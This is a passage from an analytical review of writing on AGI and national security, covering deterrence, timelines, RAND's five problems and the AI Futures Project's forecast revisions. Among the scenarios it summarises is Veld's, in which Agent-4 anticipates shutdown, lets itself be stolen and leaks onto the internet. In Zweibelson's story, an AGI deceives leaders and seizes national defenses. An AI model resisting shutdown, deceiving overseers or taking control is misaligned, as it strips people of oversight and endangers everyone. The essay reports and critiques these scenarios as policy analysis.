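| Protect and preempt | Harden or hide data centers, build spare capacity, damage the attacker's forces first | Most costs come at the start, an attacker can choose whatever is still exposed, and striking first may begin a war |
| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation that would hurt more than the attack helped | The threat is hard to believe after a small attack, and useless if nobody knows who was responsible |
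| Reassure and reward | Share technology, be open about progress, leave some data centers deliberately exposed | Rivals distrust friendly words, and intentions can change |

Threats of retaliation should work best against the largest attacks. Mueller notes that American AI work is spread over many companies and sites, so crippling it would take more than a few precise strikes. An attack on that scale would be obvious and might bring nuclear retaliation. Sabotage, hacking or the murder of a few researchers would be easier to deny, but would probably only delay the work. An attack small enough to seem safe may therefore fail to stop the project, which is a strong reason to doubt premise 5 of Katzke and Futerman's argument.

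A single national project would be an easier target. China's guarded zone in *AI 2027* protects its computers from spies and hackers but puts many of them in one place, where missiles could hit them. Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme security could have the same effect in America.

The approaches can also conflict, because a government can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller therefore favors measures that help without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers. Of these two, spare capacity is harder to provide on a short timeline because it requires building more data centers. Threats and talks can start at once, though a rival may take years to believe reassurances.

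Mueller also advises a leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI. He admits that the American government can do little about this, because companies and individuals seeking investment influence public opinion more than it does. The advice is easy to follow if the claims are exaggerated, but if they are true, keeping quiet might gain only some time, since Chinese experts can read the same research and reach the same conclusion.

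### A quick race or a long wait

Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks a long approach to AGI would be more dangerous than its arrival. While the technology is unclear, each country has to guess what the other can do and will tend to assume the worst. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty helped cause crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks misjudgment would be less likely if AGI came sooner and each side could follow the other's progress.

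She also expects AGI itself to help, mainly as a forecasting tool. By AGI, she means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many subjects. A president might use it to see that a blockade would look like the start of an invasion, or both sides might use it to see how a crisis could spread. Governments could build separate systems but agree on how to test them, so that their forecasts were comparable.

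Kreps's historical example doesn't fit her argument very well, because the atomic bomb already existed in 1945 and the crises came afterward, while governments were still learning to live with it. If AGI followed the same pattern, an early arrival would bring the dangerous years forward without removing them. Forecasting tools might shorten those years, but Kreps acknowledges that the tools could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

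Still, the total risk also depends on how long AGI takes to arrive. Kunadu calculates that a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63 percent over a century. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and over 20 years the same annual chance adds up to about 18 percent. A three-year race would be safer than that only if its annual risk stayed below about 6.5 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison shows that speed can make each year several times as dangerous and still reduce the total risk, as long as the danger ends when AGI arrives.

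Her argument also depends on openness. She wants governments to be able to track each other's computing power, energy use and test results, though she admits that China might prefer secrecy and that a country that opened up alone could end up at a disadvantage. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, thinks speed itself is the problem, because it tempts companies to cut corners. He notes that the leading AI companies' own policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do.

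Aschenbrenner's timetable would give Kreps the short wait she wants. But he also wants American laboratories to keep their work from Chinese spies, and the better they do so, the less Beijing will know about how close America is.

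## Defense writers who accept the short timeline

Some defense writers think Aschenbrenner is roughly right about the dates, and others think he could be right and want governments to plan for it. Ben Zweibelson takes the strongest position. He served in Iraq and Afghanistan and directs the Strategic Innovation Group at U.S. Space Command, though he writes in a personal capacity. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) expects AGI within a decade and thinks 2027 to 2030 may be the most crucial period humanity ever faces. Marine Corps University Press published the article on February 12, 2026, less than three months after Lindsay mocked AGI forecasts as eschatology, or beliefs about the end of the world. Zweibelson uses the term seriously, calling for a "techno-eschatological" philosophy of war.

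He cites Aschenbrenner in 14 of his 108 notes and never cites *AI 2027*. From Aschenbrenner he takes the estimate that superintelligence could follow AGI in less than a year, the size of the lead America needs, and the claim that AI laboratories are easy to steal from. He doesn't check the reasoning behind any of these, so his agreement is little evidence that they are correct. He also starts by defining AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant field, which is what most writers call superintelligence, so his definition leaves no gap between the two.

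### Boomers, doomers and groomers

Zweibelson sorts opinion about AI into three "tribes". Boomers think AI progress will hit a limit and that AI will remain a tool under human control. Doomers expect a catastrophe, either because a dictatorship gets AGI first or because AGI turns on everyone. Groomers think nobody can stop AGI but that it could bring enormous prosperity if managed carefully.

These labels describe what people expect of AI and leave out the disagreement about war. Fearon and Weisiger both suppose that AGI arrives but doubt that it would let one great power defeat another, so they fit none of the tribes. Kannegieter would presumably be a boomer, because Zweibelson extends the label to people who only want to move the dates back.

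He is right that the boomers have been losing ground. He cites a record of 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. But a higher exam score isn't evidence that submarines have become easier to find.

### A weapon that can change sides

Zweibelson argues that AGI would exceed nuclear weapons because, unlike a bomb, it could adopt aims its designers never gave it and deceive its owners. The first country to have AGI might also immediately gain an advantage that no nuclear or conventional arsenal could deter. He thinks some governments might therefore consider a nuclear first strike on a rival that was about to succeed, a possibility he says Aschenbrenner leaves out. His source is a scenario from a RAND study, which can illustrate such an attack but can't show that it is likely.

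The point about changing aims is sound, but it makes AGI less useful to a government that wants to threaten its rivals. The claim about immediate advantage comes from Aschenbrenner, and Zweibelson explains even less about how it would work. He imagines Germany receiving a century of technology in the 1920s and then invading Poland in 1938 with stealth bombers and jet fighters, while its neighbors still have the weapons of the time. Germany's lead in that example is a hundred years, but Zweibelson worries that China might be only three to six months behind America. At a century of progress per decade, that gap equals two and a half to five years of technology.

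The article begins and ends with dated stories. In the first, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. On May 27, 2030, the American AGI takes control of the country's defenses after telling American leaders that only it can stop the Chinese system. The Chinese AGI responds within 12 hours. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning people to seventeenth-century conditions. *AI 2027* also includes a theft and an AI that frightens its own government, but its two AIs make a bargain.

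In the closing story, AGI arrives only in 2030. China announces that it will seize Taiwan, and almost overnight 80 percent of Taiwanese lose the will to resist. Most of those who still want to resist don't use certain social media or have little access to computers. Russia, which is far behind in AI, then explodes four nuclear weapons in orbit. The blasts and their aftermath destroy every satellite in low and medium orbits within two days, and other countries can't agree on a military response.

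This episode supports Fearon's view more than Zweibelson's. In it, two countries have AGI, but a country without it can still do immense damage with a few nuclear weapons and escape invasion.

The collapse of Taiwan is an example of what Zweibelson calls "phantasmal war", in which AGI destroys a society's shared sense of what is real, and soldiers never leave their barracks. Fearon made an exception for mind control, so this is a gap in the case for deterrence. But there is little evidence that anyone could do it. Zweibelson cites a fraud in which, according to the victim's family, criminals used AI to impersonate a woman's granddaughter, but fooling one person over the phone is much easier than changing a nation's political loyalties.

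### What Zweibelson asks of the armed forces

Zweibelson wants officers to convince politicians, companies and universities that AGI is a contest over the survival of civilization and that the ideas behind earlier arms races won't be enough. He supports export controls and sanctions to slow China, better security at laboratories, and building the most important data centers in the United States. He also discusses Aschenbrenner's proposal to use weaker but trusted AI to monitor stronger AI.

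These requests are hard to reconcile. He wants the democracies to win the race, but he also says people couldn't understand or reliably control what they had won. He admits that victory might give the free world only a "ring-side ticket to its own destruction." If so, it isn't clear why winning is much better than a verified halt, which he mentions but thinks would be hard to impose on hostile governments.

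Zweibelson also tells the services that human operators will disappear from the battlefield in the 2030s or, at the latest, the 2040s. But he allows that estimates of AGI's arrival may be wrong by "a decade or two". If an air force stopped training pilots in 2028 because it expected machines to replace them, and the machines didn't arrive until 2048, it would be short of pilots for most of those twenty years. Zweibelson doesn't explain how a service should prepare for both an early and a late arrival.

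### Wonder weapons as one problem among five

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND ask for much less agreement about the future. They think AGI is plausible, and that its effects could be so large that the government should plan for it. Their February 2025 paper names neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* as its target and sets out five problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a Senate subcommittee that March:

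1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon".
2. It might shift the balance of power more broadly, as armed forces adopt it on a large scale.
3. It might teach people without expert knowledge to make dangerous weapons.
4. It might act on its own, against its makers' intentions.
5. The pursuit of it might make countries less secure, through an arms race or a mistaken attack.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", a hacking attack so thorough that the victim can't hack back. The victim could still retaliate with missiles. Mitre's claim is much smaller than Aschenbrenner's, which includes the destruction of nuclear forces, and it involves the kind of weapon that needs the least manufacturing. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people,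 "at the touch of a button".

On the broader shift in power, Mitre argues from military history that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it, a view close to Weisiger's and rather far from Aschenbrenner's. Fearon thinks the first two problems are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preemptive attack, but Mitre doesn't propose either. He offers his list of problems as a way to check whether the National Defense Strategy has considered AGI at all.

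In a June 2025 talk, Mitre warned that progress on one security problem posed by artificial general intelligence could make another worse (summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). For instance, hurrying to get a wonder weapon first would make a rival more likely to panic.

Press coverage can also turn a possibility into a threat. The Washington Times (2025) began its report on the testimony by saying that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for "wonder weapons" in cyberspace, and included Mitre's "might" only further down. This is ordinary journalism, but Deogin fears that a cautious plan could help start a race in this way.

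### Brundage's prediction for 2027

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, accepts a date as early as Aschenbrenner's but draws a different lesson from it. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do "almost every economically valuable task" that can be done on a computer, better and more cheaply than people. In their introduction, the editors weaken this to "most" such tasks. Brundage adds that people may keep some of the work anyway, and he takes no position on robots.

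That last qualification matters a great deal for war because AI that can do any desk job could design weapons and break into networks, but someone would still have to build the drones. Brundage therefore supports Aschenbrenner's estimate of when such AI will arrive, but not his estimate of how long weapons would take to produce.

His earlier deadlines help show how far to trust him. He expected AI to surpass people in almost all of mathematics and coding by the end of 2025. In early 2026 leading models still failed most of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but by September one had solved nearly all of them. He was wrong by months, which is a good record compared with the surveys Kannegieter relied on. Judging by Epoch AI's October tests on its own tasks, ordinary office work looks harder for AI, and his deadline for that is a year away.

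Brundage fears four kinds of crisis: a "flash war", a preemptive attack, an attack by terrorists, and AI that escapes human control. He models the flash war on the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when automated trading drove prices down before people understood what was happening. Two automated defense systems could similarly respond to each other until they were fighting, before leaders had time to use a hotline. Neither side would need superintelligence or a lead over the other, so this danger remains even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

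Brundage wants common safety standards, inspections, and penalties for countries that break the rules. Satellites can't show what a country's data centers are running, but one of his ideas could help. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most it could have computed. They then subtract the uses the country can document, and Brundage calls the remainder "dark compute". Suppose a country can do 100 units of computing a day and documents 97. If a forbidden training run needs 1,000 units, the country could complete it in about 11 months with the other 3 units a day. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and the calculation would be wrong if the country had hidden chips.

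The penalties he proposes range from cutting off chip supplies to military action in extreme cases. He says such action would differ from a preemptive strike because it would enforce a rule that countries had agreed on in advance. The distinction is fair in principle, though a government under attack might not accept it.

### Two years or ten

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI study that supplied the earlier example about submarines, also favors preparation. It cites both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* without endorsing or rejecting either. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures from national security and economics. The 18 people they thank include former defense officials, the heads of RAND and Los Alamos, and OpenAI's chief economist.

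OpenAI has an interest in the result because it sells the technology whose importance the paper describes. One proposal is that governments track how much AI output each country can produce, a measure that rises when a country buys more AI. Yet the interviews don't read like advertising, and none of the people interviewed was confident of predicting the future. Danzig thought the armed forces' ability to absorb AI mattered more than the technology, and compared the forces to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

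Pruet and colleagues make no forecast of their own. They say much of the argument about dates is now over whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. This is right for submarines, since a new class can take well over a decade to develop and build. It is less convincing for other decisions. Eight more years would allow a lot of safety research and several attempts at a treaty, and a government deciding whether to attack a data center would want to know which figure was correct.

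They are more helpful on why a small lead might suddenly matter. They suggest that steady improvement in AI could have abrupt effects in planning. If a move looks good for six steps but is a trap at the seventh, a planner that can see only six steps ahead walks into it. One that can see seven avoids it and can set such traps for others.

This is harder in war than in chess because any step may not go as expected. A planner that is right about each of seven independent steps 80 percent of the time will be right about all seven only 21 percent of the time. Pruet and colleagues allow for this by counting only the steps a system can judge reliably, but by that count, better AI may add fewer steps than its speed suggests.

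They also warn that uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments do nothing because nobody can prove that they must act. Doing nothing is risky even though it feels cautious, because science may not keep its old pace.

### What a precaution may cost

These writers use the forecast in different ways. Zweibelson and Brundage think the early date is probable, so they need evidence for it, and Zweibelson also needs evidence for the decisive advantage. Mitre and Predd need only show that the danger is possible and large. A forecast can also be used just as an exercise to explore what a government would do. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 workshop that a Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office, used several futures this way and concluded that governments must prepare for the full range, including AGI or superintelligence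 within five years. The exercise alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show that each future is likely enough to justify spending money on it.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue for preparing whether one is "bullish or bearish". They cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where governments could see the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the worst results. Their examples are all dangers that came true, but governments also spent heavily preparing for the missile gap of the 1950s, which didn't exist.

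A rough test, which is not theirs, includes both kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a decisive weapon appears, *s* the share of the harm that a precaution would prevent, and *L* the harm without it. Let *C* be the precaution's cost, *r* the amount by which it raises the chance of war, and *W* the harm of that war. The precaution is worthwhile if

$$p\,s\,L > C + r\,W$$

Suppose the weapon has a 2 percent chance of appearing, the precaution would prevent a quarter of the harm, and a war would be as bad as the weapon. Even if the precaution costs nothing, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than half a percentage point. If the weapon has a 20 percent chance of appearing, the limit is five points. The severity of the weapon's harm isn't enough to determine whether the precaution is worthwhile, because a war would be just as bad.

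| Precaution | Value if no decisive weapon appears | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises and written plans | Some, since they expose other weaknesses | Small, unless a leaked plan looks like an intention |
| Separating nuclear command from outside networks | High, since ordinary hackers exist | Probably lowers it |
| A crash program to get the weapon first | Some useful technology | Could raise it a lot |
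| Threats to attack a rival's AI projects | Almost none | Raises it directly |

So a small chance of a decisive weapon easily justifies the first two precautions but is a poor argument for the others. Several planners who take superintelligence seriously agree about the threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims for stability during the transition to AGI.

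The critics' fears are still reasonable, because officials who begin with the modest precautions may not stop there. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government after an apparent AGI breakthrough. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to cut short its normal procedures.

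That is evidence that belief in a decisive weapon can do harm even when no weapon exists. It is also a reason to plan early, because a government that has already decided what counts as a breakthrough and who must approve the response has less need to improvise. Deciding what counts may be the hardest part. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, think the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, so a plan would work better if it depended on something people can test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended military network.

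## What the authors answered and what they changed

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have answered many of their critics and revised their forecasts repeatedly since *AI 2027* came out. Leopold Aschenbrenner seems to have done neither. The project's replies are mostly about how soon AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, with very little about war.

### The replies of spring 2025

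Kokotajlo and colleagues published a round-up of criticism a few weeks after AI 2027 came out. Most of the people they answered were bloggers and podcasters who follow AI. They could not answer Fearon, Weisiger or Lindsay, whose critiques appeared later that year.

One of these critics, Max Harms, expected several American companies to race close together, without a clear leader like AI 2027's OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, if only by a few months. They added that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities."

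They estimate that people without AI's help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AI could get there in about a year. A three-month lead would then equal 25 years of ordinary AI research on average, and more near the end, when progress is fastest. If takeoff lasted two years, the same lead would equal about half as much. This is a clearer explanation than Aschenbrenner's of why a few months might matter, but it covers only AI research, not the time needed to make weapons.

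Steve Newman, another critic, objected that a hundredfold speedup needs every part of the research to go faster. His argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

One objection is that if even 1 percent of AI research can't go faster, the whole can never go more than 100 times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's answer that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the job. He accepts that a shortage of computing power could still matter a lot, but thinks better judgment about which experiments to run might make each unit of computing more than 100 times as useful.

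That answer is reasonable for AI research, but it doesn't apply to weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon takes seven years to design and three to build and test. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the weapon still takes just over three years. To finish in one year, the country would also have to build and test it about three times as fast. That may be possible, but Greenblatt's answer doesn't show that it is.

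Only one criticism in the round-up mentions an attack. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the project underestimated the gap between test scores and real work. Eli Lifland replied that its forecast already allows for that gap. Philip then objected that an 80 percent success rate, one of the forecast's thresholds, is far too low for fully autonomous work, and that "autonomous first-strike cyberwarfare" would need at least 99 percent. The chance of failure grows with the number of steps, as in the disarming strike that Fearon describes, and in a surprise attack a single failure may alert the enemy. The round-up links to a longer response by Lifland but does not itself discuss the cyberwar example.

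Kokotajlo and colleagues also responded to a scenario by a writer called Yitzi, in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. They agreed that this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance, a story that follows the most likely path will leave out all of them, even though the chance of at least one is 66 percent. This is one reason their median date was later than the year they thought most likely.

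This reply is about how a war over Taiwan would delay AI, whereas the military argument is that AI would decide the war. A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories could also shrink the American lead, because American companies buy most of the best chips and would probably be hurt more than Chinese ones.

The project also offered to bet with skeptics, and it especially wanted conditional bets on what will happen if an intelligence explosion comes in 2027 or 2028. Neither of the first two bets it confirmed was about war, but a conditional bet would suit the military claims well because it would separate doubts about the date from doubts about the weapons. Such a bet might be hard to settle, since a navy that could track every enemy submarine would keep that secret.

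### Why the lead is American

Many readers thought *AI 2027* underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project promised a fuller answer. Its *Why America Wins* bases the American lead on computing power. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. China could make up some of the difference by concentrating its chips in a single national project. If that project had 10 percent of the world's computing power, it would face a leading American company with 15 to 20 percent. This difference produces the scenario's American lead of three to six months through 2028.

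China might have more researchers, but the project thinks this would make little difference, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In its model, 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best people in the field, would make progress only 25 times faster. This conclusion is a little too strong. If every doubling of talent helped equally, a country with four times the talent would progress almost twice as fast, though that would not make up for a large shortage of chips.

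The same estimate bears on whether physical limits would slow weapons programs, a question the post doesn't raise. In the estimate, a fixed supply of chips holds the gain from an enormous increase in intelligence to a fortieth of what it might have been. Weapons programs similarly depend on factories, test ranges and the sea. Robots could eventually build more factories, so the limit wouldn't last forever, but Fearon and Weisiger could cite the estimate to support their own doubts about delay.

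The project admits that its case depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. If it doesn't happen until the 2030s, the project expects China to be in a strong position, with more energy and perhaps advanced chips of its own. If export controls stay weak, the project expects the American lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030.

The post therefore calls for Washington to enforce its chip controls much more strictly, though it says it would be better if both countries stopped racing. It warns that small differences in enforcement could decide which country dominates the future. It defends the size of the American lead in AI, but assumes the lead's military value without explaining how three to six months would bring domination. It also doesn't consider that, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a longer American lead might give China more reason to attack.

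### How fast armed forces would adopt AI

The AI Futures Project came closest to discussing fielding time in its July 2025 reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their "AI as Normal Technology" had argued that AI will take decades to spread through the most important kinds of work, because institutions are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. The reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system.

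The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. As evidence of military adoption, the AI Futures Project points out that the Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. In the scenario, the Pentagon starts contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, more than a year later than the real contracts.

This is a fair point against anyone who expects armed forces to ignore AI. But fielding time only starts when a contract is signed, and in the scenario itself bureaucracy slows integration after that. A doctor can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a squadron of drones needs crews, spare parts, training and a commander. The project offers no evidence about any of those.

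It does accept that industry faces higher barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories. It suggests that AI could help overcome these barriers by assisting with intellectual and bureaucratic work, and that laboratories with superintelligence could influence officials to cut red tape. Both ideas are plausible, and a frightened government might waive rules without any persuasion. But both rely on superintelligence to explain its own rapid spread, and neither includes an estimate of the delay that would remain.

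Competition is a better reason to expect haste. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland says that in the race ending, a country that refused to put AI in charge of an industrial explosion would be wrecked by one that accepted. Armed forces do copy dangerous rivals faster than hospitals copy each other. But Lifland is describing the scenario, and the pressure to keep up depends on how much advantage AI brings, which the military critics dispute.

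Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events. The project replies that nothing limits forecasting skill to the human level, and notes how much human forecasters have improved since the 1980s. That's a good answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't affect Fearon's point about a general who decides by tossing a coin.

### Buterin's case for the defense

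In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. That is hard to reconcile with the scenario's cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument.

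Buterin starts with the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is slightly optimistic, since one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would just about stop measles, but a 10-fold cut would not, and an engineered disease might spread more easily.

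Buterin's argument doesn't depend on a perfect defense, though. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Fearon makes much the same argument about nuclear weapons.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the long term. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many flaws, but once software developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws themselves before they release a program. Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" concerns the short term, so Buterin's long-term optimism doesn't refute it. A defender whose AI is three months behind would be exposed for those three months, plus however long it took to repair its systems.

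Buterin says his defenses would work only if the leading AI doesn't control local security forces, can't hack everyone's defenses at once, and can't persuade people they don't need to defend themselves. The first condition fails in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because the American and Chinese AIs have made a secret bargain and the second-strongest AI doesn't help anyone. The condition is easier to meet in a war between countries, where each government has its own AI and a strong reason to use it for defense. So his objection weakens the claim that the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage more than it weakens the takeover story he was criticizing.

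The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have answered Buterin, Fearon, Weisiger or Lindsay. No title in a list of its blog posts from May 1, 2025 to November 18, 2026 suggests a reply to any of them, and neither does any title on the project's own archive page for December 2025 to October 2026. Its members may have replied in interviews, in comments or on X.

The project came closest to answering Buterin two weeks after his essay, in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The reply borrows computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The project thinks a hostile superintelligence would be like Mossad, so the only real safety lies in not having it as an enemy. The joke depends on the victim being hopelessly outmatched, but Buterin's defender has an AI almost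 as good as the attacker's. The project would need to explain why that isn't enough.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario Steven Veld wrote with the team's help, offers part of an explanation. In it, two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and China is more than six months behind. Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy, and China overtakes the United States. Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers dozens of governments military technology to match America's. Buterin wants advanced AI to spread so that no one can dominate. In Veld's scenario it does spread, but the copies all work for Agent-4. Whether or not Veld had Buterin in mind, this is a serious problem for a defense that depends on everybody having a trustworthy AI.

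### Dates that moved back and then forward

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates far more often than anything else. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, the dates by which each saw a 50 percent chance of AGI arriving. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, which is stricter than the usual definition. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

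| When | What the project published or changed | Effect on dates | Effect on the military argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Corrections to its forecasting model | Lifland's median moves to 2033 | None |
| August to November 2025 | New personal forecasts, and a note on the scenario's web page | Kokotajlo moves to 2030, Lifland to 2035 | None |
| December 31, 2025 | A new forecasting model | By January, Kokotajlo is at December 2030, Lifland at January 2035 | None |
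| January 11, 2026 | Veld's scenario | None, deliberately | Smaller lead among American companies; theft puts China ahead |
| January 27, 2026 | A correction of press reports | None | None |
| February 12, 2026 | Grades for the 2025 predictions | Takeoff later and slower than in the story | Leading American companies 0 to 2 months apart |
| April 2, 2026 | A regular update | Both medians about 1.5 years earlier | None |
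| August 16, 2026 | A regular update with new methods | Slightly earlier | None |
| November 10, 2026 | An urgent update | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | New warning that China could steal the method |

In a note of November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues stressed that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Newspapers still confused the two. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasts 2027 with new forecasts of the early 2030s for AI that codes on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that such reports compared an old most likely year with new medians, and that some attributed Lifland's figures on its website to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

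The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that events had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of the scenario's 2027 would take 51 months, and takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, the project changed the takeoff estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030. It also admitted an error in a graph it had shared of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace predicted in that graph, but 104 percent of the pace in the corrected version.

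The project did not discuss how these grades affect the military argument. If takeoff lasts two years instead of one, a lead of a few months represents less AI progress. Lifland's median takeoff time was already about two years, so on his figures a three-month lead would be worth only half as much as the 2025 reply implied. The predictions graded in February include hacking, where AI was already a strong assistant to people, but nothing about armed forces, because the scenario's 2025 chapters contain no military events.

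The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction because coding ability had been doubling faster than expected and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of what full coding automation requires. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, but the forecast dates hardly changed.

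After METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

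Lifland and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and say they couldn't determine why their model had been wrong. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The central figure depends heavily on METR's estimates. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. If the pace has instead risen by METR's lower figure, a factor of 1.4, AI's contribution is about 1.3.

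The news reached defense readers within days, when Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, told readers of Defense One and Nextgov that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, covers several forecasters who had shortened their estimates, along with many skeptics. A government that set its policy by the project's medians would have treated superintelligent AI as less urgent in January 2026 and as much more urgent in November.

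When the project changed its forecast date, it should also have revised its view of America's lead over China. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast was December 2030. By then, according to *Why America Wins*, weak export controls would have left America with almost no lead. Yet Veld wrote that month that many of the scenario's dynamics would be similar in 2030 or 2035. That may be true of an AI takeover, but the project's own analysis makes it doubtful for the contest with China. Returning the forecast to 2027 restores the American lead in chips, but that lead might not last, because Lifland and colleagues now warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman researcher, and maybe the finished model.

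None of these updates includes a new estimate of when the drones, interceptors or robot armies would be ready. Those dates come from the same plot as the story's takeoff. In the interview with AXRP, Lifland says the team made few changes that moved the takeoff by a year or two or altered its speed, because they would have taken so much work.

### No revision from Aschenbrenner

No reply to critics or revised edition of *Situational Awareness* turned up in the military critiques, the press coverage of Aschenbrenner's essays or the outside grading of his predictions. He may have commented in interviews or social media posts that this search missed.

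Other people have checked his forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight major predictions against the evidence of mid-2026. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The grades predate METR's study, so the predictions about the speed of AI research might get better grades now.

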